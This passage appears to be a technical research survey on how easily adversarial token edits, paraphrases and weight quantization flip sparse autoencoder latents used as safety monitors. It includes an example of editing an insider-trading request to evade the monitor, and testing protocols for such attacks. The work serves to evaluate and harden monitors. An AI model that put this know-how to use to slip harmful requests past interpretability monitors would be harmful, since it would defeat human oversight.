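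When Lee and Heimersheim pushed hidden states along the decoder columns of inactive latents, the predictions changed more than they did with completely random directions. How the columns compared with the more realistic random directions depended on the SAE, and columns from SAEs with fewer active latents had larger effects. In an earlier write-up of the experiments, Daniel (2024) suggested that these columns might line up better with the directions in which hidden states vary most. If so, a large effect on the predictions wouldn't show that the SAE had found the model's own concepts.

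These results are averages, and Lee and Heimersheim warn that the pattern was less clear in individual cases. Averages can also hide individual differences in flip tests. If 99 edits each have a divergence of 0.001 nats and one has 1.9, the mean is 0.02, which is close to neither value.

Averages also hide how abruptly a plateau can end. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, moving an early hidden state towards that of another text, typically about 40 units away, had little effect on the last layer at first. The last layer changed most sharply after about 21 units on average, roughly halfway to the other state.

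This makes the plateau a more plausible explanation for some flips than for others. A latent near its cutoff can switch while the hidden state is still on the plateau. But after the strongest edits in the previous sections, a text shared no more top latents with its original than an unrelated text would. A change that large seems likely to move the hidden state off any plateau, which should change the predictions too.

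In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found plateaus in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, all much larger than GPT-2 small. They rotated an early hidden state (at layer 2 by default) towards a chosen direction without changing its length, then measured how much a hidden state near the end of the model changed. They note that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the change and the measurement. The main SAE on Gemma 2 9B reads a much later layer than layer 2, so the plateau there may do less to keep the model's predictions the same.

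The main comparison involves contrastive directions, which are average differences between the hidden states of paired prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In preliminary tests on three of the six models, moving along these directions left the plateau at much smaller angles than moving along SAE decoder columns, which mostly behaved like random directions. The June 2026 paper uses a more sensitive test, which mixes two directions and checks whether the hidden state can move further along the mixture than along either direction alone before leaving the plateau.

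To describe the result, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim model the response as a function of

$$w_1|v_1|^p + w_2|v_2|^p$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the sizes of the change along the two directions and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the model's sensitivities to them. If $p = 2$, the response has the same quadratic form as the KL approximation used earlier to calculate the cheapest flip, and the individual directions have no special status. An exponent above 2 means that the model is more sensitive to the pure directions than to mixtures of them.

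The exponent was about 2.3 for contrastive directions and about 2 for random ones. SAE decoder columns, tested only on Gemma 2 9B, fell in between. So the model seems to respond differently to SAE directions than to random ones, but the difference is smaller than for directions built from a known contrast. The results held when the response was measured by KL divergence instead of by distance between hidden states.

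At $p = 2.3$, an even mixture of two directions with equal sensitivities has to be about 5% larger than a change along either one alone to have the same effect. If the formula also held for 50 directions, which nobody has tested, the figure would be 29%. Spreading a change over many latents would therefore only slightly reduce its effect on the later layers.

The effect of a hidden-state change on the model's predictions depends strongly on its direction. In these experiments, the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive, measured by KL divergence. Readers can therefore infer little about the predictions from the length of a change alone. The experiments also don't measure flips directly, because they move the state along decoder columns, while encoder rows determine when a latent switches.

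### Reporting flips at a stated KL limit

The most useful result is the share of all trials in which the latent flipped and the divergence stayed within the limit:

$$R(\tau) = \frac{\text{trials with a flip and } KL \le \tau}{\text{all trials}}$$

Suppose a tester runs 200 trials, the latent flips in 120, and 30 of those flips have a divergence of at most 0.01 nats. The flip rate is 60% without the output condition and 15% with it. Of the 120 flips, 25% left the predictions nearly unchanged. The 15% and 25% figures are both worth reporting, under separate names.

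Calculating $R(\tau)$ from edits that a search has already chosen gives only a lower bound. The searches by Li and colleagues pick the token that changes the latents most, regardless of how much the predictions change. They may therefore skip a weaker edit that flips the latent while keeping the divergence within the limit. To find such an edit, a search has to reject candidates whose divergence is too large and choose among the rest. For an SAE at layer 30 of 42, checking a candidate's divergence means running the remaining layers, which adds about 40% to the compute for that candidate. Only candidates that flip the latent need this check.

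A test also needs to control for the size of the input change. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026), a case study on a model of brain recordings, compared latents' responses to a change in alpha waves, a common brain rhythm, with their responses to a sham change. Much of the difference disappeared once the comparison controlled for the size of the change. For text, a tester can compare the chosen edits with random edits that move the hidden state equally far, and check whether the chosen edits flip the latent more often.

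A report that other people can compare with their own results would include:

1. The KL limit, chosen before the test, and the flip rate at several other limits, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 nats.
2. The positions scored, the order of the two distributions in the KL formula, and whether the limit applies to the largest divergence or to the sum.
3. The divergence for each winning edit, with the median, the 95th percentile and the maximum over all of them, measured on the original model without the SAE in the forward pass.
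4. Whether the top token stayed the same, how far the hidden state moved, and the latent's score before and after the edit.
5. The same measurements for random replacements at the same positions, matched for the size of the hidden-state change.

When the SAE is used as a monitor, the tester should also check directly for the behaviour the monitor is supposed to catch. An attack that hides a harmful request from the SAE succeeds if the model still gives the harmful answer, even in different words, and an edit that exceeds the KL limit of 0.01 nats may still achieve this.

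## Comparing adversarial edits with ordinary rewording

A one-word edit can change the meaning of a text, in which case some latents should flip. A KL limit filters out edits that change the model's predictions, but it doesn't measure how often harmless rewording would flip the same latents. To find out, a tester has to compare the edits found by search with other edits of the same size.

### When a latent ought to flip

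*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear case of a justified flip. Nguyen and colleagues compared 150 negated English sentences, such as "He is not happy with the price", with copies that leave out the negation. One latent in an SAE for the model Qwen3.5 9B was active at the full stop in 107 of the negated sentences and in none of the affirmative ones. The full stop is the same token in both versions, so the latent was responding to the negation earlier in the sentence. When the researchers added a multiple of the latent's decoder column to the hidden states, the model negated its translations of 97% of affirmative test sentences.

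A latent in an SAE for Gemma 3 4B responded mainly to the negating word itself. It was active on "not" or "cannot" 150 times in the 150 negated sentences but seldom elsewhere, so a test that measures activations only at the last position would probably miss it. Deleting "not" from one of these sentences takes a single edit, and if the latent then turns off, it is working properly.

### How much meaning one edit can change

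Li and colleagues use edit distance as a stand-in for distance in meaning, which they assume lies between $L_1$ and $L_2$ times the number of edits. They don't estimate $L_1$ or $L_2$, and the assumption is useful only if the two are fairly close.

In the headline "Colgate to cut workforce", replacing "cut" with "trim" hardly changes the meaning, while adding "not" before "to" reverses it, though each change is one edit. If people rated these changes in meaning 0.2 and 8 on a ten-point scale, $L_1$ could be at most 0.2 and $L_2$ would have to be at least 8, so a limit of one edit would allow changes in meaning that differ by a factor of 40. If a complete rewording took eight edits and people also rated it 0.2, $L_1$ could be at most 0.025 and the factor would grow to 320.

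A search makes this worse because it looks for the token that changes the latents most, and it is likely to choose one that also changes the meaning a lot. This can happen even if the average one-token edit changes the meaning only slightly.

The assumption's upper bound supports the claim that an untargeted edit changed the text's meaning only slightly. For targeted edits, the lower bound supports the claim that the edited text is still far in meaning from the second text, because the two are still many edits apart. Readers can often check this second claim directly. In one published example, replacing "commit" with "Ethereum" in a request about insider trading raised the overlap with "How do traditional analog watches work" from 28.7% to 57.9%. The edited request still has nothing to do with watches, so its new meaning doesn't explain the rise.

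Researchers who attack text classifiers ran into the same problem years earlier. *TextBugger* (2018) noted that edit distance can't guarantee that two texts have similar meanings. One remedy is to give edits different weights. In *Semantically-informed distance and similarity measures for paraphrase plagiarism identification* (2018), replacing "question" with "query" adds little to the distance because the words are related, and inserting a word adds more the further it is from a chosen general word. This handles synonyms well, but it would probably give inserting "not" a small weight because the word is so common.

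Another remedy is to compare whole sentences with a sentence encoder, a model that turns each sentence into a vector. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) reports that encoders agree with human judgements better than counts of shared words do, but that people still have to decide how similar two sentences must be. That decision can greatly change the result. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) notes that when earlier researchers required a closer match, the success rate of attacks fell by more than 70%. It also notes that encoders often miss changes of meaning.

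### The synonym control

Li and colleagues included one comparison with ordinary rewording. For each text, they asked GPT-4.1-mini for 50 versions that each replace one token with a synonym, and let it choose the positions. They then averaged the results over the 50 versions:

| Model and SAE width | Overlap left with the original | Selected latents switched on | Selected latents switched off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
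| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 | 73.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 | 70.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 | 71.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 | 68.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | 66.2% | 0% | 0% |

Searched tokens left an overlap of only about 20–30% with the original on the main SAE, so they clearly changed the latents more than synonyms did. For the targeted results, Li and colleagues point out that the best overlap between an edited text and an unrelated one was only about 15 percentage points lower than the overlap between an original text and its synonym-edited version.

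The zeros in the last column support only the narrow conclusion that synonyms don't switch off the latents most active on a text. Switching those off takes a search, or at least a more unusual word. The zeros for switching latents on add no evidence, because the search never switched those latents on either.

The synonym tests were all untargeted, so their 0% is best compared with the untargeted searches, which switched off roughly 30% of their latents in the first version of the study. The headline figure of about 90% for switching latents off isn't comparable because it appears to come from targeted searches. Nobody has reported how often synonyms switch off the latents used in the targeted tests.

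Synonyms can still switch other latents, despite the zeros for the selected ones. The selected latents had the highest or lowest values on the text, so most were probably far from their cutoffs. In the Llama SAE, which uses TopK, the top $k$ latents are normally the active ones, so the 66.2% in the overlap column means that a synonym switched off about a third of them on average. Anyone monitoring a moderately active latent should therefore expect ordinary word choice to flip it sometimes.

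The control has two further weaknesses. First, producing 50 different versions of a headline of 5 to 10 tokens takes 5 to 10 synonyms for every token, and words such as "to" have hardly any. Some of the replacements must have been poor synonyms or repeats, and Li and colleagues report no check that they kept the meaning. Second, the control compares the mean of 50 synonym replacements with the best of many search candidates.

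### Commas, names and adjectives

Two studies from 2026 show how much ordinary edits change the active latents when nobody selects the latents in advance. Mei and Ma changed 1,000 prompts in six ways and read 27 SAEs at the last token of a phrase that stayed the same. These are their averages for four of the changes:

| Change | Example, starting from "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater." | Active latents switched off |
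| --- | --- | --- |
| Word swap | "Maya" → "Olivia" | 13% |
| Punctuation | comma after "tickets" | 19% |
| Irrelevant sentence | "The office window was closed before lunch." added in front | 47% |
| Format label | "Prompt:" added in front | 48% |

Punctuation edits switched off more latents on average than name swaps, even though in the examples swapping the name changes who bought the tickets and the comma makes no difference a reader would care about. The comparison doesn't control for how close each edit was to the token where Mei and Ma read the SAE, which may explain part of the difference.

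On Li and colleagues' scale, the word swaps left an overlap of roughly 87%, and the irrelevant sentences left about 55%. Searched tokens left an overlap of 20–30%, so they seem to disturb the latents more than a whole irrelevant sentence does. This comparison is rough because the models, texts and reading positions differ.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested edits that add a detail without contradicting the original text. They started from prompts such as "This is a shovel", added up to five suitable adjectives ("yellow shovel"), and recorded which SAE latents were active at the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents turned off, and the share grew as they added more adjectives. Because a yellow shovel is still a shovel, they had expected the adjectives to add latents and leave the existing ones on.

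Some of these losses may be reasonable, for instance if a latent for shovels in general is replaced by one for coloured tools. Bolik and colleagues doubt that this explains most of them, because the losses were similar in SAEs designed to prevent such replacements. They also found that the overlap between a category's latents and those of its members had almost no correlation with how typical each member seems to people. The number of latents that change is therefore, like edit distance, a poor measure of how much the meaning changed.

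### Feature sensitivity

For a single latent, the natural baseline is its feature sensitivity. Huang and colleagues define it as the probability that a latent active on a text $x$ stays active on a random paraphrase $x'$:

$$S_t = P\big(t \text{ active on } x' \,\big|\, t \text{ active on } x\big)$$

The quantity $1 - S_t$ is how often ordinary paraphrasing switches the latent off. If 40% of paraphrases switch a latent off, an attacker who switches it off in 45% of trials has added little. Huang and colleagues warn that a low $S_t$ is not always a fault, since some latents rightly encode wording or grammar that a paraphrase changes.

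The idea goes back to earlier work, including Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, who used new texts instead of paraphrases. They asked whether a latent that seems to stand for, say, harmful requests is active on harmful requests in general or only on some of them. For each latent, they did the following:

1. They ran 2 million tokens of ordinary text through the model and collected 15 snippets that activated the latent, each with 10 tokens of context on either side. Ten were the strongest examples, and the other five came from a random draw that favoured stronger activations.
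2. They gave GPT-4.1-mini the snippets, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for new texts that share whatever the examples have in common.
3. They ran 10 new texts through the model and the SAE, and recorded the share on which the latent was active.

They left the latent's label out of the prompt. In early trials, adding an automatically written label made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because such labels are often too general. Leaving it out also prevents a bad label from lowering the score.

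Tian and colleagues kept a latent only if it had at least 15 examples in the 2 million tokens and at least 90% of its shortened snippets still activated it. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, these filters excluded 51% of latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of 1 million. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this favours common latents and simple ones that don't depend on long contexts. The filters might exclude a rare latent, such as one for distress.

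Their closest analysis covers an SAE with 1 million latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled latents, 2,061 passed the filters, and most of those had high sensitivity. For 1,347 of the 2,061, a language model could predict the latent's activity from its label with a score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 still had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less.

With 10 texts per latent, individual scores are noisy. If the texts were independent, a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time. But chance can't account for all 82 low scores. If every well-explained latent had a true sensitivity of 0.9, only about two of the 1,347 would score that low.

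A more serious worry is that GPT-4.1-mini may have written texts that don't fit the latent. Tian and colleagues tested this by showing annotators several real examples for a latent alongside one new text, without revealing where the new text came from. The annotators rated 102 such cases:

| Source of the new text | Number | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated, failed to activate the latent | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples, one text "unrelated" |
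| Real example that activated the latent | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Generated for a different latent | 16 | all "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

So people could barely tell the failures from real examples, but the sample is small, and the true gap could be around 20 points instead of four. At least one annotator was one of the researchers, although the blinding reduces the risk of bias. Eight well-explained latents scored zero. For three of them, this may be because the generated texts began with the words meant to activate the latent, leaving it no earlier context.

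If the failures are real, the latents respond to something narrower than what people see in the examples. The label then describes the active texts correctly but misleads anyone who takes an inactive latent to mean the concept is absent. A sensitivity test can't detect the opposite error, where a latent turns on without the concept.

Latents in wider SAEs were less sensitive on average. In Gemma Scope, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 at a width of 65,000 and 0.85 to 0.87 at 1 million. The average latent that passed the filters in the widest SAEs therefore failed to activate on about one in seven similar texts, even without adversarial editing. The decline persisted after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often latents are active, and it appeared in all seven types of SAE they tested. The filters removed more latents from the wider SAEs, so the true decline is steeper if the excluded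 latents are less sensitive than the rest.

At a given width, SAEs with more active latents had slightly higher average sensitivity. Huang and colleagues found the opposite for rare latents in TopK SAEs, so we can't infer how an SAE's rare latents behave from its average sensitivity.

### Running the comparison

A tester can measure the effect of a search by replacing one token with a synonym, a random token or a token found by the search, then comparing the results. All three tests need the same texts, edited positions and latents, with the latents read at the same position.

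The number of attempts matters as much as the kind of token. Suppose one random token in 1,000 switches a given latent off. A tester then has about a 5% chance of finding one that works in 50 random tries, and a 63% chance in 1,000. Li and colleagues try up to 1,000 candidates per position in their single-latent searches, so even an unguided search of that size could look like a successful attack.

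1. At each position, collect the synonyms that fit into one token, and ask a person to confirm that they keep the meaning. Report the average flip rate, and how many latents flip under at least one synonym.
2. Draw as many random tokens as the search tries candidates. Report the average flip rate for these too, and whether any of them flipped the latent.
3. Run the search, and apply the same KL limit to all three kinds of edit.
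4. Include some edits that should flip the latent, such as deleting "not" for a negation latent. If these fail, the latent's label is already in doubt.
5. Mix the edited texts and ask people who don't know their source whether the concept in the label is still present. For a layoffs latent, the question is whether the text still reports layoffs, which is easier to answer than whether two texts mean the same.
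6. Report the differences between the three flip rates, calculated text by text, with their uncertainty.

Suppose the best synonym flips the latent in 5% of texts, the best of 1,000 random tokens in 50%, and a gradient-guided search in 60%. The gradients would then add only 10 percentage points over random tokens, and most of the flips would come from trying many out-of-place words. That would be a concern for anyone whose monitor processes typing errors, computer code or mixed languages, even if no one is trying to fool it. If random tokens flipped the latent in only 8% of texts, the flips would depend mostly on the guided search, and the main concern would be an attacker who can run one.

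## Predicting which latents flip most easily

A monitor usually depends on a handful of latents, so an average flip rate is of limited use to its operator. At the earlier estimate of about nine minutes per latent, searching for edits that flip each of a thousand latents on one sentence would take about six days. A quick way to predict which latents are likely to flip would let a tester concentrate the search on those. The obvious candidate is the margin, and Huang and colleagues tested how well it predicts which latents turn off when someone paraphrases the text.

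### Margins and paraphrases

They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The main ones have 12,288 latents and k = 128. GPT-4o paraphrased 150 texts twice each, with instructions to keep the meaning and length but change the words and sentence structure. The researchers checked the paraphrases by hand and kept 295 pairs. They then sorted the latents selected on each original text into eight equal groups by margin:

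| Margin on the original | Average rank on the original | Average rank on the paraphrase | Dropped out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 0.16 | 120 | 156 | 94.1% |
| 0.16–0.34 | 104 | 133 | 89.6% |
| 0.34–0.56 | 88 | 120 | 83.0% |
| 0.56–0.88 | 72 | 99 | 67.7% |
| 0.88–1.31 | 56 | 80 | 44.7% |
| 1.31–2.1 | 41 | 57 | 20.3% |
| 2.1–4.5 | 26 | 38 | 8.0% |
| above 4.5 | 10 | 13 | 0.6% |

The trend is clear, but the 94.1% probably overstates how often active latents turn off. The groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 295 times 128, so they seem to include every latent in the top 128, even those with negative scores that the ReLU had already set to zero.

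The ranks also suggest that the dropout count includes latents that stayed in the top 128 with a score of zero or less, some of which would have been off from the start. In the fourth group, 67.7% of latents dropped out, although the group's average rank on the paraphrase was 99. If dropping out meant falling below rank 128, nearly all the dropouts would have to land at rank 129 while the others climbed from about rank 72 to rank 37, which is unlikely.

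Huang and colleagues also summarise the relationship with an AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen latent that dropped out had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen latent that stayed on. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. At layer 8 the AUROC was 0.728. The eight groups above would give about 0.90, so the two results must come from different sets of cases. The lower figure probably covers only latents that were actually on, which makes it the safer one for a tester to use.

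At six other layers of GPT-2, the AUROC ranged from 0.850 (layer 4) to 0.747 (layer 11). Layer 8's AUROC of 0.728 is lower than those of layers 9, 10 and 11, so it doesn't fit the smooth decline with depth that Huang and colleagues describe. It comes from a single trained SAE, while the others are averages over two, so it may be somewhat low by chance.

A smaller check on a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B avoids the problem with negative scores. It covers 9,174 cases from 148 pairs, or 62 per text, close to the 67 latents that this SAE has active on average:

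| Margin on the original | Average margin, original | Average margin, paraphrase | Turned off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.34 | 61.8% |
| 0.20–0.55 | 0.37 | −0.02 | 48.5% |
| 0.55–1.4 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 28.6% |
| 1.4–3.1 | 2.13 | 1.68 | 11.3% |
| 3.1–7.6 | 4.70 | 3.95 | 3.8% |
| above 7.6 | 16.46 | 15.50 | 1.5% |

The AUROC estimated from these groups is about 0.80. The margin is therefore a fairly good but far from perfect predictor of which latents flip under ordinary rewording, with both kinds of cutoff.

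The table also shows what the margin leaves out. Huang and colleagues suppose that a paraphrase changes the margin $m$ by a random amount with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the chance that the latent turns off is

$$P(\text{off}) = \Phi\left(\frac{-m-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. In the four groups nearest the cutoff, paraphrasing lowered the margin by about 0.4 on average. Some decline is expected, because a latent that is only just on may owe that to the exact wording.

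Matching the rates in the table requires a $\sigma$ of about 1 for latents just above the cutoff and about 7 for the farthest group. With a $\sigma$ of 1, a latent with a margin of 16 would practically never turn off, yet 1.5% of the farthest group did. Either the scores of strongly active latents move more, or a few paraphrases move them exceptionally far. Either way, a tester needs to compare the margin with how much that latent's score normally moves.

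### The roles of k and width

Huang and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 with three widths and three values of $k$, using three random starts for each of the nine combinations. They report the feature sensitivity of rare latents:

| Setting | Values | Rare-latent sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $k$, averaged over widths | 32 / 64 / 128 | 0.645 / 0.591 / 0.497 |
| Width, averaged over $k$ | 3,072 / 6,144 / 12,288 | 0.575 / 0.589 / 0.570 |

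Sensitivity falls steadily as $k$ grows and hardly depends on width. But reconstruction improves with $k$, so someone choosing an SAE by reconstruction error alone would tend to pick one whose rare latents are less stable.

The decline doesn't have to mean each latent becomes more fragile. Suppose the six highest scores on a text are 9, 7, 3, 2.8, 2.6 and 2.5. With $k = 2$, the selected latents are 6 and 4 above the best unselected score. With $k = 4$, the same two are 6.4 and 4.4 above it, so they are slightly harder to displace. But two more latents now count as active, and their margins of only 0.4 and 0.2 lower the average.

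A lower cutoff could explain why Tian and colleagues found slightly higher sensitivity in SAEs with more active latents. They based their test texts mostly on each latent's strongest examples, and a lower cutoff helps strongly active latents stay active. This is a guess because training with a different $k$ also changes the latents.

The two studies also differ on width. Tian and colleagues found that wider SAEs were less sensitive even within the range of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Huang and colleagues covered a narrower range on GPT-2, where a gradual decline would be harder to see. When they increased the width from 16,384 to 65,536 on Gemma 2 9B, with $k$ fixed at 64, rare-latent sensitivity fell slightly, from 0.672 to 0.647. On Qwen2.5 1.5B it fell from 0.987 to 0.929, but they quadrupled both width and $k$, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of width.

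A small gap between the scores on either side of the TopK cutoff does not mean that an SAE's latents flip easily. Huang and colleagues measured how often this gap is less than 0.01. In GPT-2, the share rises with $k$, from 10% to 54%, while sensitivity falls. It is 74% in the wider Qwen SAE, where rare latents are very stable, and 19% in the wider Gemma SAE, where they are much less stable. The gap involves only the last selected latent and the first unselected one, so a tester should record the margin of each latent they care about.

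The choice of texts affects measured sensitivity nearly as much as $k$ does. The same GPT-2 SAEs scored 0.585 on the 148 pairs used for most comparisons and 0.467 on 1,712 pairs from other texts. This 12-point difference is close to the 15-point difference between $k = 32$ and $k = 128$, so sensitivities are comparable only if they are measured on the same texts.

Huang and colleagues also retrained SAEs with a penalty that applied when active latents fell below competing latents on a paraphrase. This raised rare-latent sensitivity on the larger set from 0.467 to 0.555 but didn't help on Gemma.

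### What averaging over tokens changes

In the GPT-2 paraphrase test, Huang and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all tokens in a text and ran the SAE once on the average, instead of running it on each token. This is another limitation for anyone hoping to reuse the margins.

Because the encoder is linear before the cutoff is applied, a latent's score on the average state is the average of its scores on the tokens. Suppose a latent scores 6 at one token and −0.5 at 19 others. Its average score is −0.175, so it counts as off, even though a monitor that reads every token would detect it. The test therefore favours latents that respond a little to many tokens over latents that respond strongly to one.

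One of their controls suggests how large this effect is. Rare latents, defined as those on for at most 5% of individual tokens, stayed on for 69% of paraphrases of a text that activated them, but they were also on for 45% of paraphrases of unrelated texts. Averaging seems to activate much the same latents on many texts, so a latent can stay on through a paraphrase without tracking the text's meaning. A tester who reads the SAE at one position should measure margins and drop rates there instead of using these figures.

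### Changing the weights and keeping the text

Another way to look for fragile latents is to change the model's weights instead of its input. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) simulated quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. The simulation reduced the weights of Gemma 2 2B from 16 bits to between 8 and 4, while the text and the SAE stayed the same. Duan compared each latent's values before and after on about 500,000 tokens.

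At 7 bits, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell by 5.6%, yet 18.7% of active latents "degraded". At 6 bits, 48.7% degraded, while perplexity rose by 4.0% under one evaluation method and fell by 3.5% under another.

Duan classified each latent by the correlation between its old and new values across all tokens. A latent survived if the correlation was above 0.9, was degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and was damaged if it was lower, so a degraded latent has not necessarily flipped. No latent was damaged at 7 or 6 bits.

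Two invented latents show how far correlation and flips can come apart. Both are off at nearly all of 1,000 tokens:

| Values where the latent was on | New values at those tokens | Flips | Correlation | Duan's category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 4, 6 | 5, 3, 4 | 0 | 0.87 | degraded |
| 10, 10, 1, 1, 1 | 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0.99 | survived |

The second latent turned off at three of its five active tokens and still survived easily, because the large values dominate the correlation.

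Perplexity is also an average over a whole corpus, so it can improve while many individual predictions change, and Duan found that the logits moved more at 7 bits than at 8. The unmodified model had a perplexity of 459 under one method and 46 under the other, both high for a model of this kind. The result is a reason not to judge latents by perplexity, but it is much weaker evidence than the KL check described earlier.

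A latent's peak activation in the original model predicted survival better than any other single statistic Duan tried. At 6 bits, 5% of latents in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived in Gemma, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, 13% and 96% survived. A regression that combined peak activation with three other statistics reached an AUROC of 0.97 for Gemma and 0.92 for Pythia.

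Part of this follows from using correlation, since noise of a given size lowers the correlation less when a latent's values are large. Similarly, a latent far above its cutoff takes more noise to flip. But peak activation is a latent's highest value on any text. A latent with a peak of 40 may be only 0.1 above its cutoff on the text being tested, so peak activation can't replace the margin measured on that text.

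### Are rare latents more fragile?

Anyone monitoring for something unusual, such as distress, will probably depend on rarely active latents. Huang and colleagues found such latents fragile under paraphrase. Duan found them no more fragile than others once the regression took activation strength into account. Tian and colleagues, who wrote new texts similar to a latent's examples, found almost no relationship with frequency. The three studies measured different things:

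| | Paraphrased text | Rounded weights | New, similar text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable means | latent stays on | values correlate above 0.9 | latent is on for the new text |
| Rarest latents included | on for 0.5% of tokens | on for 0.1% of tokens | on for about 0.00075% of tokens |
| Result for rare latents | sensitivity 0.585, against 0.956 for common ones | survive slightly better after controls | correlation of sensitivity with frequency −0.06 |

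Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies use the word "rare". Huang and colleagues call a latent rare if it is active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens. This excludes about 74% of the live latents in their main SAE, which are active even less often. The SAE that Tian and colleagues studied most closely has 1 million latents, of which 107 are active per token on average. At most about 2% of those latents can be active on more than 0.5% of tokens, so nearly all of them would fall below the GPT-2 study's range for rare latents.

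The comparison with common latents is also less informative than it looks. A common latent is on for at least half of all tokens, so it would almost certainly stay on anyway. The main GPT-2 SAE has only 24 of them. Latents in the middle group, on for 5% to 50% of tokens, had a sensitivity of 0.617, barely above the 0.585 for rare ones. In SAEs of the same size trained on 1 million tokens instead of 10 million, rare latents had a higher sensitivity than the middle group, at 0.748 against 0.661.

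Duan's regression controls for each latent's mean value over all tokens, including the zeros. With that mean held fixed, a rarer latent has to be stronger when it is on. For example, a latent with a mean of 0.01 averages 0.5 when on if it is on for 2% of tokens, but 5 if it is on for 0.2%. Rarer latents may therefore seem to survive more often because they are stronger, rather than because they are rare. Without any controls, Duan also found that frequently active latents survived less often.

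Other kinds of stability don't establish which latents flip most easily. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) set the smallest 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights to zero and trained a new SAE on the pruned model. The new SAE had close matches for 76.0% of the rarest fifth of latents but only 14.6% of the most frequent fifth.

Training several SAEs on an unchanged model gives the opposite result. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. Latents that almost never reappeared in the other SAEs were active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for latents that almost always reappeared.

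Activation strength is a more consistent predictor than frequency. The latents that reappeared in that study included more with very high average values. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) predicted reappearance with an AUROC of 0.780 from a latent's average value when on, but only 0.610 from its frequency. Their best single predictor, at 0.816, was how closely a latent's decoder column resembles its ten nearest neighbours. They had expected crowded latents to be less reproducible, but found they were more so. Crowding may not predict flips, though. Tian and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between a latent's similarity to its single nearest neighbour and its sensitivity.

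The margin doesn't fully explain all the results on paraphrases, rounded weights and new texts. Huang and colleagues have direct evidence that latents with small margins are more likely to drop out. They also say that rare latents tend to lie closer to the cutoff, but they don't publish margins by frequency or check whether rarity still matters among latents with equal margins. Duan's results fit the margin explanation, since weak latents are affected most, but Duan didn't measure margins.

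The margin explains the results on new texts least well. Tian and colleagues modelled their texts mainly on a latent's strongest examples, where its margin should be large, yet some well-labelled latents failed on at least half the texts. One possible cause is feature absorption, in which, for example, a latent for mathematics stays off whenever a more specific latent for algebra is on. A latent with a large margin on one text can still be absorbed on another. The margin is therefore best suited to small edits of a known text. Rarity alone is a poor reason to rank a latent as fragile.

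### Are well-labelled latents easier to flip?

Li and colleagues suggest that latents with clear meanings are more vulnerable because they respond selectively, instead of being consistently high or low. Their evidence is the pair of Neuronpedia latents described earlier, which they did not compare with a group of badly labelled latents.

The suggestion is partly true by definition. A latent that is almost always on is hard to turn off, and a dead one can't be turned on, so the latents that a search can flip must be somewhat selective. But a badly labelled latent can be just as selective, for example by responding only to certain fragments of words.

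Evidence from ordinary rewording points slightly the other way. Tian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between a latent's sensitivity and how well a language model could predict its activity from its label. Better-labelled latents were a little more reliable, but label quality accounted for only about 6% of the variation in sensitivity. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that latents with reproducible decoder columns tend to have labels that predict their activity better.

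Neither study ran an adversarial search, so the suggestion could still be right for attacks. Researchers could test it by pairing well-labelled and badly labelled latents that have similar frequencies and starting margins, then running the same search on both.

### Ranking three latents

No published study appears to have tested whether margin, frequency, peak activation or label quality predicts which latents an adversarial search will flip. Results from paraphrases may not carry over to such searches. The latent for "hurled" and "fled" turned off even at tokens where its activation had been close to its highest recorded value. Tokens found by search also turned off some of a text's most active latents, which synonyms never did in the tests by Li and colleagues.

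The reason may be that the two kinds of edit test different things. Paraphrases move a latent's score by whatever amount the new wording happens to produce. A search looks for the token that moves it most, so the gradient should matter more than the typical change. A tester can measure both before running a search:

1. Run the SAE at the position the monitor uses, and record each latent's score and cutoff. For an active TopK latent, take the highest unselected score as the cutoff, or zero if that is higher.
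2. Reword the text about 20 times, have a person confirm the meaning, and record the mean and standard deviation of the change in margin. The formula for $P(\text{off})$ then gives an expected drop rate.
3. Calculate the gradient of each latent's score with respect to the token embeddings. Dividing the margin by the length of the longest gradient estimates the smallest embedding change that would turn the latent off.

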